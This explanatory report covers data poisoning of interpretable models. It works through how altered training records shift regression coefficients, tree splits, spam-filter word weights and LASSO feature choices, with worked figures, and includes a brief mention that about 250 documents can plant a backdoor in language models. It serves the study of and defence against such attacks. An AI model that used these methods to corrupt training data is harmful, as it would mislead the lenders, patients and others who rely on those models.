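# Data Poisoning and Strategic Data Manipulation of Interpretable Machine Learning Models

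## Interpretable models, their training data and who controls it

Data poisoning means adding or altering a machine-learning model's training records so that the model behaves as the manipulator wants. An interpretable model is one whose whole decision rule a person can read and follow, such as a short table of points or a handful of if-then rules. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such models partly because people can check them. But checking the rule does not check the data it was learned from. Someone who controls enough of the right records can change the rule without making it longer or harder to read, and without tampering with the training software.

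### From loan records to a readable rule

Supervised learning starts from past cases with known outcomes. Suppose a lender has 10,000 records, one for each closed loan. Each record contains features, which are facts the lender had when the borrower applied (income, savings, time in the current job, missed payments), and a label, which is whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A training algorithm searches for a model that predicts the labels from the features with as little error as possible. The lender then applies that model to new applicants, whose outcomes are still unknown. This is classification because the label takes one of two values. Predicting a quantity, such as the amount lost on a default, would be regression.

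*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) finds no universal consensus on which models are interpretable, but general agreement that scores, regressions, rules and decision trees are comprehensible as long as they have few parameters. The lender could use any of these four families.

The first is the linear score, which can be written out as a points card. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Hanselle, Heid and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as checking a set of features, adding points for each one that the case satisfies, and comparing the total with a threshold.

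| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | +3 |
| Income below 20,000 | +2 |
| Less than a year in current job | +1 |
| Savings above 5,000 | −2 |
| **Refuse at a total of** | **3 or more** |

An applicant with a missed payment, an income of 18,000, three years in the job and savings of 6,000 gets 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 points, so the lender refuses the application. Linear and logistic regression add up in the same way, but with decimal weights instead of whole points. Intensive-care doctors have used a score of this type, APACHE III, since the early 1990s to estimate a patient's risk of death.

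A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to the next question or to a decision. The end points are called leaves.

```
Missed a payment in the past year?
  yes: Savings above 5,000?
         yes: LEND
         no:  REFUSE
  no:  Income below 20,000?
         yes: Less than a year in current job?
                yes: REFUSE
                no:  LEND
         no:  LEND
```

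Under this tree, the same applicant gets the loan, but neither model is necessarily faulty. Vidal and Ferry consider it ordinary for several models to reach nearly the same accuracy on the same data while relying on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect.

A rule list is a column of if-then rules. The lender goes down the column and stops at the first rule that fits.

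```
IF missed a payment AND savings of 5,000 or less   THEN REFUSE
ELSE IF missed a payment                           THEN LEND
ELSE IF income below 20,000 AND under a year in job THEN REFUSE
ELSE LEND
```

The order of the rules matters a great deal. The second rule applies only to people with savings, because the first has already covered everyone else. Without the first rule, it would look reckless. This list makes the same decisions as the tree. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that any tree can be turned into a rule list in this way, with one rule for the path to each leaf.

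The last family is the additive model, which works like a points card but uses a curve to set each feature's contribution. For example, the contribution from income may fall steeply up to 20,000 and then flatten out, while savings have their own curve. The sum of these contributions determines the decision. On paper, the model appears as one small graph per feature. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, call sparse additive models with step-shaped curves the most common models for financial risk scoring at present.

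All four get their contents from the same kind of calculation. Rudin and colleagues write it as

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) \; + \; C \cdot \text{Penalty}(f)$$

where $f$ is a candidate model, $\mathcal{F}$ is the family it comes from (all trees, say), $z_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ training records, Loss measures how badly $f$ predicts that record, Penalty measures how complicated $f$ is (for a tree, the number of leaves), and $C$ sets how much accuracy the owner will give up for simplicity. They also allow hard constraints on the form. The penalty depends on $f$ alone. The records enter only through the loss. So the penalty can keep a tree short, and it gives no assurance at all about whether the questions in the tree are the right ones.

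A small calculation shows how little it can take. Suppose 40 past borrowers had missed a payment and had little in savings, and that 22 of them defaulted while 18 repaid. A leaf that follows the majority refuses such people. Now let somebody relabel three of the defaults as repaid. The count becomes 19 to 21 and the leaf lends. If the rest of the tree stays as it was, something else happens too: both answers to the savings question now lead to a loan, the question no longer earns its place, and the penalty removes it. The altered tree is shorter than the honest one. (A reader with experience of credit might well stop at a branch that lends to everybody who has missed a payment. Whether readers do notice such things is an empirical matter.)

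### Interpretable, disclosed, open to inspection

Interpretability, disclosure and open training data are easily confused. A model is interpretable if a person who has it can understand how it works. It is disclosed if outsiders have it. Its training data are open to inspection if someone other than the owner can look at the records used to train it.

Zhong and colleagues deliberately separate the first two. Their lender uses a decision set, an unordered collection of rules, and refuses anyone who satisfies at least one of them. US credit law gives a refused applicant the right to a specific explanation, but the lender does not want a competitor to rebuild the model by collecting explanations. It therefore gives reasons that are true but narrower than the rule. If the rule is "income below 5,000", the lender may tell a 19-year-old that it refuses people aged 20 or younger with an income below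 5,000. Zhong and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it contains every condition of the rule that the applicant met. It may also contain other conditions, and their method picks the ones that make the explanation apply to as few training records as possible.

One could object that the young applicant will now believe her age counted against her. Zhong and colleagues reply that the lender could have split the rule into two, one for people up to 20 and one for everybody older, without changing any decision, and the narrow reason would then have been the complete rule. This is logically correct but less helpful to an applicant who wants to know what to change. It also means that a person can have a perfectly faithful explanation and still know very little about the model.

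Secrecy and complexity are separate problems, and a model can have one without the other, but papers in this area use the same terms for both. Zhong and colleagues use "transparent" in their title to mean disclosed. Vidal and Ferry use "transparency" for models that people can understand directly, and they assume full access to the model. Rudin and colleagues counted a formula as a black box if it was either too complicated to understand or proprietary, so a proprietary three-line rule would be a black box. Their main example is COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending that courts across the United States use. Its makers keep the formula secret, but Rudin and colleagues argue that it seems no more accurate than a very sparse tree with a couple of variables.

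Whether the training data are open is a separate question from whether the model is open. In the setting of Zhong and colleagues, both are proprietary. But a hospital could publish its points card in a journal and keep the patient files closed, for privacy reasons that few people would dispute. Readers would then know that a given symptom adds 3 points, but they could not find out which patients' data produced that value or whether those patients existed.

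### Who can change what

Four roles matter, and one organisation often fills several of them. A data supplier contributes records. A data curator decides which records, features and labels enter the training data. A model owner chooses the model family, trains the model and deploys it. An auditor examines the model, the data or both on someone else's behalf.

| Party | In the loan example | Labels | Features | Whole records | Which records stay |
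|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Applicants, brokers, other lenders | Sometimes | In its own records | Can add its own | Can withhold its own |
| Data curator | The lender's data team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model owner | The lender's credit department | Through the curator | Through the curator | Through the curator | Through the curator |
| Auditor | A regulator or outside firm | No | No | No | No |

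The "sometimes" in the first row depends on who supplies the data. A loan applicant states her own income, so she controls a feature, but the label, whether she repaid, comes from the lender's records. A lender that sells its old loan files to another lender controls both. The curator has by far the most control and can use it without falsifying anything. The auditor changes nothing, and what an audit can establish depends on which of the other columns the auditor can see.

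The model owner can also use a cruder method, leaving the data alone and editing the points card by hand. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as AI 100-2 E2025, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call direct control of a model's parameters model poisoning. They distinguish it from data poisoning, in which an adversary inserts or modifies training records. They date the first known case of data poisoning to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008 researchers poisoned a spam filter with spam messages full of words from ordinary mail, so that the retrained filter began to block ordinary mail too. Later work extended poisoning to tables of health and financial data, the kind of data on which interpretable models are usually used.

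Three related things can look like data poisoning. One is evasion, which means altering an input after the model has been trained. An applicant who inflates her income on a new application may get one loan, but the points card doesn't change. The distinction between evasion and poisoning blurs, though, because lenders retrain. Once her loan closes, the false income enters the training data alongside the loan's true outcome and begins to influence the card.

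Honest errors can also introduce flaws into training data. Vassilev and colleagues leave flaws without an adversary outside their taxonomy, which is sensible for a security document, but a clerk's typing mistake and a saboteur's edit have the same effect on training if they produce the same records. The difference is that a saboteur can choose which records to change. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, cites work in which random label changes did far less damage than well-chosen ones. In the leaf described earlier, it takes three errors in the same direction among the 40 borrowers to reverse the decision. Three errors scattered at random over 10,000 loans would almost certainly not all fall in that leaf.

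Strategic data shaping, finally, steers a model through the selection, measurement or reporting of data, and every record in it may be true.

### Describing a manipulator

Security researchers describe the attacker before the attack, since a defence that works against one attacker may be useless against another. Cinà and colleagues and Vassilev and colleagues both describe attackers by their goal, capability and knowledge. Stating the attacker's budget separately helps.

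Data poisoning attacks are usually classified by their goal. An indiscriminate attack, also called an availability attack, tries to make the model wrong as often as possible. A targeted attack tries to change the prediction for one person or group while leaving the model's other predictions intact. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen feature or pattern, so the manipulator has to alter both the training data and the later input. Vassilev and colleagues observe that availability attacks usually show up in ordinary accuracy figures, whereas targeted attacks are notoriously hard to defend against. Attacks on a group are particularly relevant to readable models because researchers define the group by matching on a few features, which is also how a decision tree defines each leaf.

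An attacker's capability is determined by which parts of the training data in the table above they can change. Changing only the recorded outcomes is called label flipping. An attacker who can change features but not labels is under what Vassilev and colleagues call a label limit, and their attack is called a clean-label attack. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared platform but antivirus software assigns the label.

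Manipulators' knowledge ranges from white-box, where they have the training data, the model and the training settings, to black-box, where they can do little more than submit cases and see the answers. Gray-box lies in between, and one example in the taxonomy is someone who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. Anyone who has read a published points card is in this position. Disclosing a model therefore gives outsiders part of the knowledge that an attack needs, though it gives auditors the same knowledge. Most of the literature assumes white-box attackers anyway, because a defence that works against them also works against attackers who know less.

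The poisoning budget is the number or share of training records that the manipulator can change. Cinà and colleagues sort attacks into those that need up to 10% of the training set, up to 30%, or more, and they doubt that attackers could realistically control a large share in many applications. This share can be misleading, since the three relabelled loans were 0.03% of the lender's file but 7.5% of the relevant leaf. Recent attention has gone mostly to language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes.

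For example, a broker might want loans for clients who have missed payments (goal). The broker fills in the application forms but cannot access the repayment ledger (capability). The broker has read the points card but has never seen the lender's file (knowledge), and submitted 200 of the 10,000 loans (budget, 2%).

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The manipulator cannot set the model directly and has to work through the training. That gives the problem its shape, an optimisation with another optimisation inside it:

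$$\max_{D' \in \mathcal{B}(D)} \; A(w^*) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad w^* \in \arg\min_{w} \; L(D', w)$$

- $D$ is the training data as it would have been without interference, and $D'$ is the data that the training algorithm actually receives.
- $\mathcal{B}(D)$ is the set of all data sets that the manipulator could turn $D$ into. Capability and budget define it: "relabel at most three loans", for example.
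- $w$ stands for everything that training determines, which is the points on a card, the curves of an additive model, or the questions and leaves of a tree.
- $L(D', w)$ is the training loss of $w$ on the data $D'$, with the penalty for complexity included.
- $\arg\min$ means "the values of $w$ that make this as small as possible", and $w^*$ is the one that training returns.
- $A(w^*)$ is a number that measures how well the finished model serves the manipulator.

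The goal goes into $A$. For an indiscriminate attack Cinà and colleagues set it to the model's loss on a separate set of clean records $V$, so that the manipulator maximises the very quantity that the owner wants small. For a targeted attack there are two terms, which amount to

$$A(w^*) = -L(V, w^*) - L(V_t, w^*)$$

where $V_t$ holds the target cases with the labels that the manipulator would like them to have. The first term rewards good predictions on everybody else. A targeted manipulator thus has the same interest as the owner in a model that performs well in general, which is why a good accuracy figure is weak evidence that nobody has interfered.

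The manipulator does not alter the training procedure. It still finds the best model for the data it receives, and an inspector who examined the code would find it in order. Training also still penalizes complexity, so the resulting model $w^*$ is a short tree or a small scorecard, with no room for the thousands of odd exceptions that a large neural network could hold. This limits what a manipulator can plant, but it also means that anything planted will look tidy.

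The problem is hard to solve exactly because each candidate $D'$ requires retraining the model. Cinà and colleagues note that even choosing the best labels to flip is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case, so researchers use approximations. How good these are depends on the model family. In a linear model with a smooth loss, a small change to one record typically changes $w^*$ slightly, in a direction that can be calculated. A tree does not respond gradually in this way. In the leaf with 40 borrowers, relabelling one loan leaves the decision unchanged, relabelling a second produces a tie, and relabelling a third reverses the decision.

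## Shifting the coefficients of linear models

For linear regression, the two-level problem is much easier than it looks, because a manipulator can use an exact formula to calculate how an added record would change the coefficients, without retraining the model. The formula also explains much of what researchers have found in experiments, whether the manipulator wants to raise the model's error, change one coefficient, or get a different decision for one person.

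### The effect of one added record

Least squares, the standard way of fitting a regression, picks the coefficients $b$ with the smallest sum of squared residuals. A residual is the gap between a record's actual outcome and the model's prediction. Let $X$ be the table of features, with one row per record and a column of ones for the constant term, and let $y$ be the column of outcomes. At the best fit, the residuals cancel out against every column of $X$:

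$$X'(y - Xb) = 0$$

Now add a record with features $x$ and outcome $y_0$. The new coefficients $\hat b$ have to satisfy the same condition with one more term in it:

$$X'(y - X\hat b) + x\,(y_0 - x'\hat b) = 0$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $\hat b - b = (X'X)^{-1}x\,(y_0 - x'\hat b)$. The right-hand side still contains $\hat b$, but only through the record's residual under the new model, and that equals its residual under the old model divided by $1 + h$. So

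$$\hat b - b = \frac{(X'X)^{-1}x\,(y_0 - x'b)}{1 + h}, \qquad h = x'(X'X)^{-1}x$$

Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, get the same result from a standard identity for matrix inverses.

The term $y_0 - x'b$ is the residual under the old model. The leverage term $h$ measures how unusual the record's features are compared with those already in the data. The matrix $(X'X)^{-1}$ is large in directions where the existing records vary little, so a record far out in such a direction has a large effect.

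A small example shows why the damage requires both an unusual $x$ and a large residual. Five records have $x = y = -2, -1, 0, 1, 2$, so the fitted line has slope 1 and passes through all of them. Each row below adds one record to those five.

| Added record $(x, y)$ | Residual | $h$ | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 0 | 1.8 | 1 |
| (0, −10) | −10 | 0.2 | 1 |
| (2, −2) | −4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| (4, −6) | −10 | 1.8 | −0.43 |

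The record at (4, 4) is far from the others but lies on the line, so it changes nothing. The record at (0, −10) is badly wrong but is in the middle of the data, so it lowers the whole line without tilting it. The record at (4, −6) is both far from the others and wrong, and it reverses the sign of the slope. A reader of the new model would conclude that $y$ falls as $x$ rises, although five of the six records fit the opposite rule perfectly. At $x = 4$ the old line predicted 4 and the new one predicts −2.43, which is 64% of the way to the false outcome, a share that always equals $h/(1+h)$.

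The shift is also proportional to the residual. If $y$ is unbounded, a single record at $x = 4$ can move the slope to any value.

One precaution is to reject records outside the normal range, for example by accepting only values of $x$ and $y$ between −2 and 2. One false record can then lower the slope to 0.5 at most, and two can lower it to 0.11. Three false records, two at (2, −2) and one at (−2, 2), make the slope negative, at −0.07. The range check therefore makes the attack harder but does not prevent it, since the manipulator now needs three records out of eight instead of one out of six.

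Real data sets are larger. With 1,000 copies of each of the five points, one record at (4, −6) lowers the slope only from 1 to 0.996. Making the slope negative takes 455 such records, or 8.3% of the enlarged file. With the range check, it takes more than 2,500 records, a third of the file. A larger data set therefore reduces the effect of a single false record, but not the effect of false records that make up a fixed share of the data.

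Relabelling an existing record can do more harm than adding a false one, because it also removes a true one. If the outcome of an existing record changes by $\delta$, the coefficients change by $(X'X)^{-1}x\,\delta$. Changing the record (2, 2) to (2, −2) lowers the slope to 0.2, whereas adding (2, −2) as a sixth record lowers it only to 0.5.

Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, has no exact formula of this kind. A close approximation has the same structure, with each existing record weighted by how uncertain its prediction is. Because the outcome is 0 or 1 and the prediction lies between them, no residual can exceed 1. This limits how wrong a false loan record can be, so the manipulator has to rely more on unusual feature values or on adding more false records.

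### Raising the overall error

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, tried to make linear models as inaccurate as possible. They attacked least squares and three variants that penalise large coefficients: ridge regression (which penalises their squares), LASSO (their absolute values) and the elastic net (both). Their data covered doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. The false records made up 4% to 20% of the training set and stayed within the range of the genuine data.

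The method of Jagielski and colleagues starts with some false records, calculates how a small change to each would affect the model's error, and adjusts the records to increase the error until it stops rising. This works because a linear model changes smoothly as its data change. Earlier attacks adjusted only the features of each false record and left its outcome fixed. Jagielski and colleagues adjusted both, and in the best case, with other changes to the method, their attack produced 6.83 times the error of an earlier one. The largest error they report is 155.7 times that of the model trained on clean data.

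The false records ended up roughly where the one-record formula would place them. The calculation pushed their outcomes away from the fitted line, and the most effective records lay near the corners of the permitted range, where leverage is high. The attack did less harm on the loan data, which a straight line already fitted poorly, than on the house data. For LASSO with 20% poison, the strongest attack listed gave a mean squared error of 0.038 on loans and 0.369 on houses. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a false record can lie further from the genuine records when the genuine records are close to the line.

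Such errors could harm patients taking warfarin, since too much of it causes bleeding and too little allows clots. With 20% poison, LASSO's recommended dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. (The paper's text describes these figures as averages, but its table lists them as quantiles.) With 8% poison, the dose still changed by at least 75% for half of the patients.

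Few people could falsify a fifth of a medical data set, so Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) tested a more realistic amount of poison in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*. The 59 contributors to the warfarin data supplied 1.7% each on average, so Müller and colleagues added 2%, about as much as one dishonest contributor could supply. Their attacker knows nothing about the model and has only a smaller sample of similar data. The attack raised the mean absolute error of the typical model from 8.49 to 11.07, and the number of patients with an acceptable dose, within 20% of the correct one, fell by 21%. On 26 data sets from various fields, adding 4% poison doubled the mean squared error of most of the seven types of model they tested.

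Poisoning the warfarin data raised the error of Huber regression, which gives less weight to large residuals, only from 8.40 to 8.46. In the experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, however, Huber regression sometimes did worse than no defence. A difference in leverage probably explains the conflict. Müller and colleagues gave their false records the features of real cases and made only the outcomes extreme, and Huber's weighting limits the effect of such outcomes. Records in the corners of the feature range also have high leverage, which the weighting does not counteract.

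The simplicity of a linear model is part of its weakness here. Müller and colleagues took an attack that Jagielski and colleagues had designed for linear models, one that places false records in the corners, and tried it on a neural network. With 10% poison the network's error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. Hardly any genuine records lie in the corners, so the network could fit the false records there and the true ones elsewhere. A linear model has one coefficient per feature for everybody and can't make such exceptions. (Complexity is no general protection, though: false outcomes placed among genuine records damaged the nonlinear models too.)

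### Changing one coefficient

People who use interpretable models often care about the coefficients as much as the predictions. A lender may want to know whether savings matter, and a hospital may want to know whether a drug helps. Li and colleagues studied a manipulator who wants to shrink a coefficient until its feature appears irrelevant, enlarge it, or reverse its sign.

Li and colleagues limited the false record by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared feature values and squared outcome. The one-record formula gives the new coefficient directly, so the inner problem disappears, leaving a single optimisation. It is not convex, which usually means that a search can get stuck at a suboptimal answer, but they transformed it into a problem with an exact solution. No other record of the same length can move the coefficient further in the chosen direction. The model's owner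 can do the same calculation to see how far one false record could move each coefficient.

They tested it on 536 records of returns on the Istanbul stock exchange, which the model predicted from seven international indexes. One designed record moved the fourth coefficient much further than the best of 10,000 random records of the same length. The length limit was 0.2, so at least one of the eight returns in the false record had to be 7% or more, which is a big but possible move for a stock index.

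The sixth and seventh coefficients also changed considerably, which would have given anyone comparing the new model with an older version more reason to be suspicious. Li and colleagues therefore gave the manipulator a second aim, to keep the other coefficients unchanged. There is no exact formula for the solution to this problem, but their numerical method found the best solution in all their tests. With a length limit of 1, one record brought the sixth coefficient to zero and barely changed the others. But this limit is five times the earlier one, and a range check might well catch a record that used all of it.

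Li and colleagues also considered a manipulator who edits the features of existing records according to a single pattern, for example by changing one column. They found that once the total size of the edits reaches the smallest singular value of the feature table, the coefficient can move without limit. This value measures how much the records vary in the direction in which they vary least, and it is close to zero when one feature nearly duplicates another. If income and savings rise and fall together in the lender's file, the data contain little information about which should get the points, and a small edit can change which one does. Predictions for ordinary applicants may hardly change, since the two features usually agree.

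### Word weights in spam filters

Readable linear models met deliberate manipulation early on, in e-mail. A naive Bayes spam filter is a table with one weight for each word:

$$\text{weight}(w) = \log \frac{\text{share of spam messages that contain } w}{\text{share of ordinary messages that contain } w}$$

The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, like a points card with thousands of rows, and blocks the message if the total is high enough. The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence.

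Suppose a user has received 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 ordinary ones, and "invoice" appears in 10 of the spam messages and 100 of the ordinary ones. Its weight is $\log(0.01/0.1) = -2.3$, so it makes a message look less like spam. If a spammer sends 100 more messages that contain the word, and the user correctly marks them as spam, the word appears in 110 of 1,100 spam messages and its weight rises to $\log(0.1/0.1) = 0$. The spammer has controlled only the wording of the messages, and every label in the training data is still correct.

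Each message adds at most one to a word's count, however unusual the message is, so leverage has no effect here. But a single message can contain thousands of words and so change thousands of weights at once, more precisely than any single record could in a regression.

In 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on a spam filter named POPFile. In the first he added random words to spam, but only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second he sent one user 10,000 messages and used the feedback to find a few words that worked, which was effective but impractical. Both attacks were mainly evasion, since they aimed to get a message delivered. But the added words also enter the table when the filter retrains, and Stern, Mason and Shepherd measured the effect that same year. When spam contained common English words, the proportion of blocked messages that really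 were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The filter had begun to block more ordinary mail, which was the deliberate aim of the 2008 attack described earlier. The early evidence was mixed, though, as Lowd and Meek reported in 2005 that regular retraining defeated the attacks they tried, even when the retraining data contained some poisoned messages.

### Changing which features the model uses

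A points card with five rows usually starts from a file with many more candidate features, and something has to choose among them. LASSO does this automatically. Its penalty on absolute values sets the weaker coefficients to exactly zero, and only the remaining features appear in the model. With mean squared error as the loss, feature $j$ stays out as long as

$$\left| \frac{2}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{ij}\, r_i \right| \le \lambda$$

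where $x_{ij}$ is the value of the feature in record $i$, $r_i$ is that record's residual, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Each false record contributes its own product of feature value and residual to the sum. A feature just below the threshold needs only a small push to enter the model, and it may displace a similar feature that would otherwise have been there.

*Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and Brown, 2018; first presented at a conference in 2015) tested LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net on malware detection. Carefully designed poison, less than 5% of the training set, made LASSO's choice of features close to random. This matters more for an interpretable model than the same loss of accuracy would, because people take the presence of a feature as a finding and tend to take its absence as one too.

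How much the attacker has to know is less clear. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that feature selection by LASSO can be safe, with high probability, from an attacker who cannot see the training data and yet highly vulnerable to one who can. The proof uses data that almost always contain one "unstable" feature, which LASSO leaves out of the model but a few false records could bring in. The unstable feature varies from sample to sample, so an attacker can find it by examining the data but would otherwise have to guess.

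This result gives a hospital or lender a reason besides privacy to keep its records closed, but it is an existence proof and may not hold for a given data set. Secrecy seems to offer little protection against an attacker who only wants to raise the overall error. Jagielski and colleagues found that false records designed using substitute data usually did about as much damage as those designed using the real training set.

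### Harming one group

A linear model uses one boundary between acceptance and refusal for all applicants. To change its decisions about one group, such as divorced applicants, a manipulator has to tilt that boundary for everyone. The other records limit how far it can tilt, and decisions about some groups are much easier to change than decisions about others.

*Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* measures how groups differ in their susceptibility to poisoning. It uses a linear support vector machine, a classifier designed to leave a wide margin between its boundary and the records on either side. The model predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each group consists of people who earn less than that and share up to three characteristics, such as education and marital status. The attack adds false records to the training data until the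 model classifies at least half of the group's members in the test data as earning more than $50,000.

The experiment covered 4,338 groups. For 1,602 of them (37%), no attack was necessary because the clean model already made the mistake. For the others, the number of false records needed varied widely. The clean model perfectly classified both divorced craft and repair workers and people who had never married, but the attack needed 281 false records for the divorced workers and 1,490 for the people who had never married.

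The number of false records needed depended on the damage to everybody else and had no clear relation to group size. The closer the honest model's loss on the clean data was to that of a model that got the group wrong, the fewer false records the attack needed. In artificial data with two features, groups at the edge of a cluster were easy targets because the boundary could move over them without affecting many other records. Groups in the middle had neighbours on all sides, and one of them took more than 800 false records. The attack was also easier when many people with the same characteristics as the group really did earn more than 50,000 dollars, because their records already favoured the wrong answer.

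These factors leave a lot unexplained. Groups that were alike in size, share of high earners and the clean model's accuracy could still differ greatly in how many poisoned points the attack needed, including two groups whose descriptions were almost identical apart from relationship status. The counts also depend on one attack algorithm, which is efficient but does not necessarily find the smallest number of points. And every attack pushed people towards the higher income class, which many lenders would count in an applicant's favour. Different neighbours would affect an attack in the other direction, so the groups that were easy to favour may not be easy to harm.

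### Changing the decision for one person

The smallest target for an attack is the model's decision about a single person. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) asked how many training labels someone would have to change to get the decision they want in one case. One of their examples is a loan applicant who wants the model to approve her. The manipulator can only flip labels, and knows that the model is linear but not how the owner trains it.

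They define the robustness $r$ of a data set, for one target case, as the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and also gives the target the desired label. A flip is necessary wherever that classifier disagrees with the original label, so the definition amounts to

$$r = \min_{f} \; \#\{\, i : f(x_i) \neq y_i \,\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_t) = y_t$$

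where $f$ ranges over all linear classifiers, $x_t$ is the target case and $y_t$ the label that the manipulator wants for it. In words, $r$ is the number of training errors made by the best linear classifier that gets the target "right" from the manipulator's point of view. For one image of a handwritten 0, two flipped training labels were enough to allow a linear classifier that reads it as a 4.

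Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether $r$ is below a given number is NP-complete. The problem is NP-hard, like choosing the best labels to flip, but a proposed answer can be checked quickly by counting a classifier's errors. They show that it is hard by translating vertex cover, a well-known hard problem, into it. Vertex cover asks for the smallest set of points in a network such that every link has a chosen point on at least one end.

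In the translation, every point becomes a record with a negative label and a feature of its own. Every link becomes a record with a positive label, the features of its two end points, and one extra feature that all the links share. The target has only the extra feature, and the manipulator wants it to be negative. That forces the weight of the extra feature below zero. A link's record can then stay positive only if at least one of its end points has a positive weight, but a positive weight makes that end point's own record positive, so its label has to flip. Choosing the fewest flips is therefore the same task as choosing the fewest points. In a triangle, for example, the answer to both is two. (The argument takes the classifier's constant term to be zero. With a free constant, the construction needs additional records to hold it in place.)

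Computing $r$ exactly is infeasible for large training sets, so their tool, RobustRange, computes a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, it splits the training set into parts, solves each part exactly and adds up the results. The sum cannot exceed $r$, because the best classifier for the whole set is also a candidate for each part, and the best classifier for a part makes no more errors there than any other candidate. For the upper bound, RobustRange adds many copies of the target with the desired label, trains an ordinary classifier, and counts its errors on the original training set. If that classifier gives the target the desired label, it meets the condition in the definition, so $r$ cannot be higher than its error count.

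Gupta and colleagues ran RobustRange on 15 data sets. They then flipped the labels identified by the upper bound, retrained, and recorded how often the target's prediction came out as the manipulator wanted. These are five of the results, averaged over all the test cases in each data set:

| Data set | Training records | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound as share | Desired prediction after retraining |
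|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Letters | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 | 2.9% | 55% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87.2 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Tweets (word features) | 18,000 | 7.7 | 4,256 | 23.6% | 100% |
| Loans | 11,200 | 111.2 | 3,548 | 31.7% | 93% |

The gap between the bounds is very wide. The average lower bound was above 1 in only four of the 15 data sets, so for most of them the tool rules out almost nothing. This is largely due to splitting the data, because a linear classifier can usually fit a part without error when the part has fewer records than features.

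A more basic difficulty is that the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exist, not that training would choose it. With the digits, about 11 flips made such a classifier possible, but training produced the desired prediction only 17% of the time, so a real manipulator would often need more flips.

On messier data, a real manipulator may need far fewer than $r$ flips. The definition requires a perfect fit, so $r$ includes all the errors that any linear model would make on that data. If the owner accepts a model that makes $e$ errors on its training data, as few as $r - e$ flips could be enough for an attack. This seems to happen on the loan data, where an older method by Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), which requires knowledge of the model, found sets averaging only 42 labels, compared with RobustRange's average lower bound of 111. The comparison is rough because the older method found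 an answer for only 60% of the applicants, and its flips led to the desired prediction in just 46% of cases. Still, a lender should not treat the lower bound as the number of false labels it can safely ignore.

Gupta and colleagues also suggest that someone who disagrees with a decision could ask for the smallest set of training labels that might have produced it, look for mistakes among them, and contest the decision if she finds any. The lender would first have to give her access to its training data, and the average applicant in the loan data would have 3,548 labels to check under the upper-bound method.

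## Changing the splits of decision trees and the rules of rule lists

False records change a decision tree abruptly. Several changed records may have no effect, and then one more can replace the split at the root and everything below it. The number of records needed depends on how close the features' scores were when the tree chose that split.

### A near tie at the root

Finding the best possible tree is computationally hard, so standard algorithms build trees greedily from the top. They try every available question on all the records, keep the one that separates the outcomes best, send the records down the two branches, and repeat the process in each branch. The usual yardstick is information gain, which rests on entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is:

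$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of the group that repaid. Entropy is 1 for an even mix and 0 when everybody has the same outcome. The gain of a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy of the two groups it creates, weighted by their size:

$$G = H(p) - \left(\frac{n_1}{n} H(p_1) + \frac{n_2}{n} H(p_2)\right)$$

Suppose a lender has records on 100 past applicants, 50 of whom repaid. It knows whether each had a high or low income and whether each lived in postcode group A or B.

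| Group | People | Repaid (true labels) | Repaid (after three flips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, postcode A | 31 | 30 | 30 |
| High income, postcode B | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| Low income, postcode A | 19 | 8 | 10 |
| Low income, postcode B | 31 | 2 | 2 |
| All with high income | 50 | 40 | 39 |
| All with low income | 50 | 10 | 12 |
| All in postcode A | 50 | 38 | 40 |
| All in postcode B | 50 | 12 | 11 |
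| **Gain from asking about income** | | **0.278** | **0.222** |
| **Gain from asking about postcode** | | **0.205** | **0.259** |

With the true labels, the entropy is 1 before any split. Splitting on income leaves two groups with an entropy of 0.722 each, an information gain of 0.278. Splitting on postcode leaves an entropy of 0.795 in each group, a gain of 0.205, so income becomes the root split.

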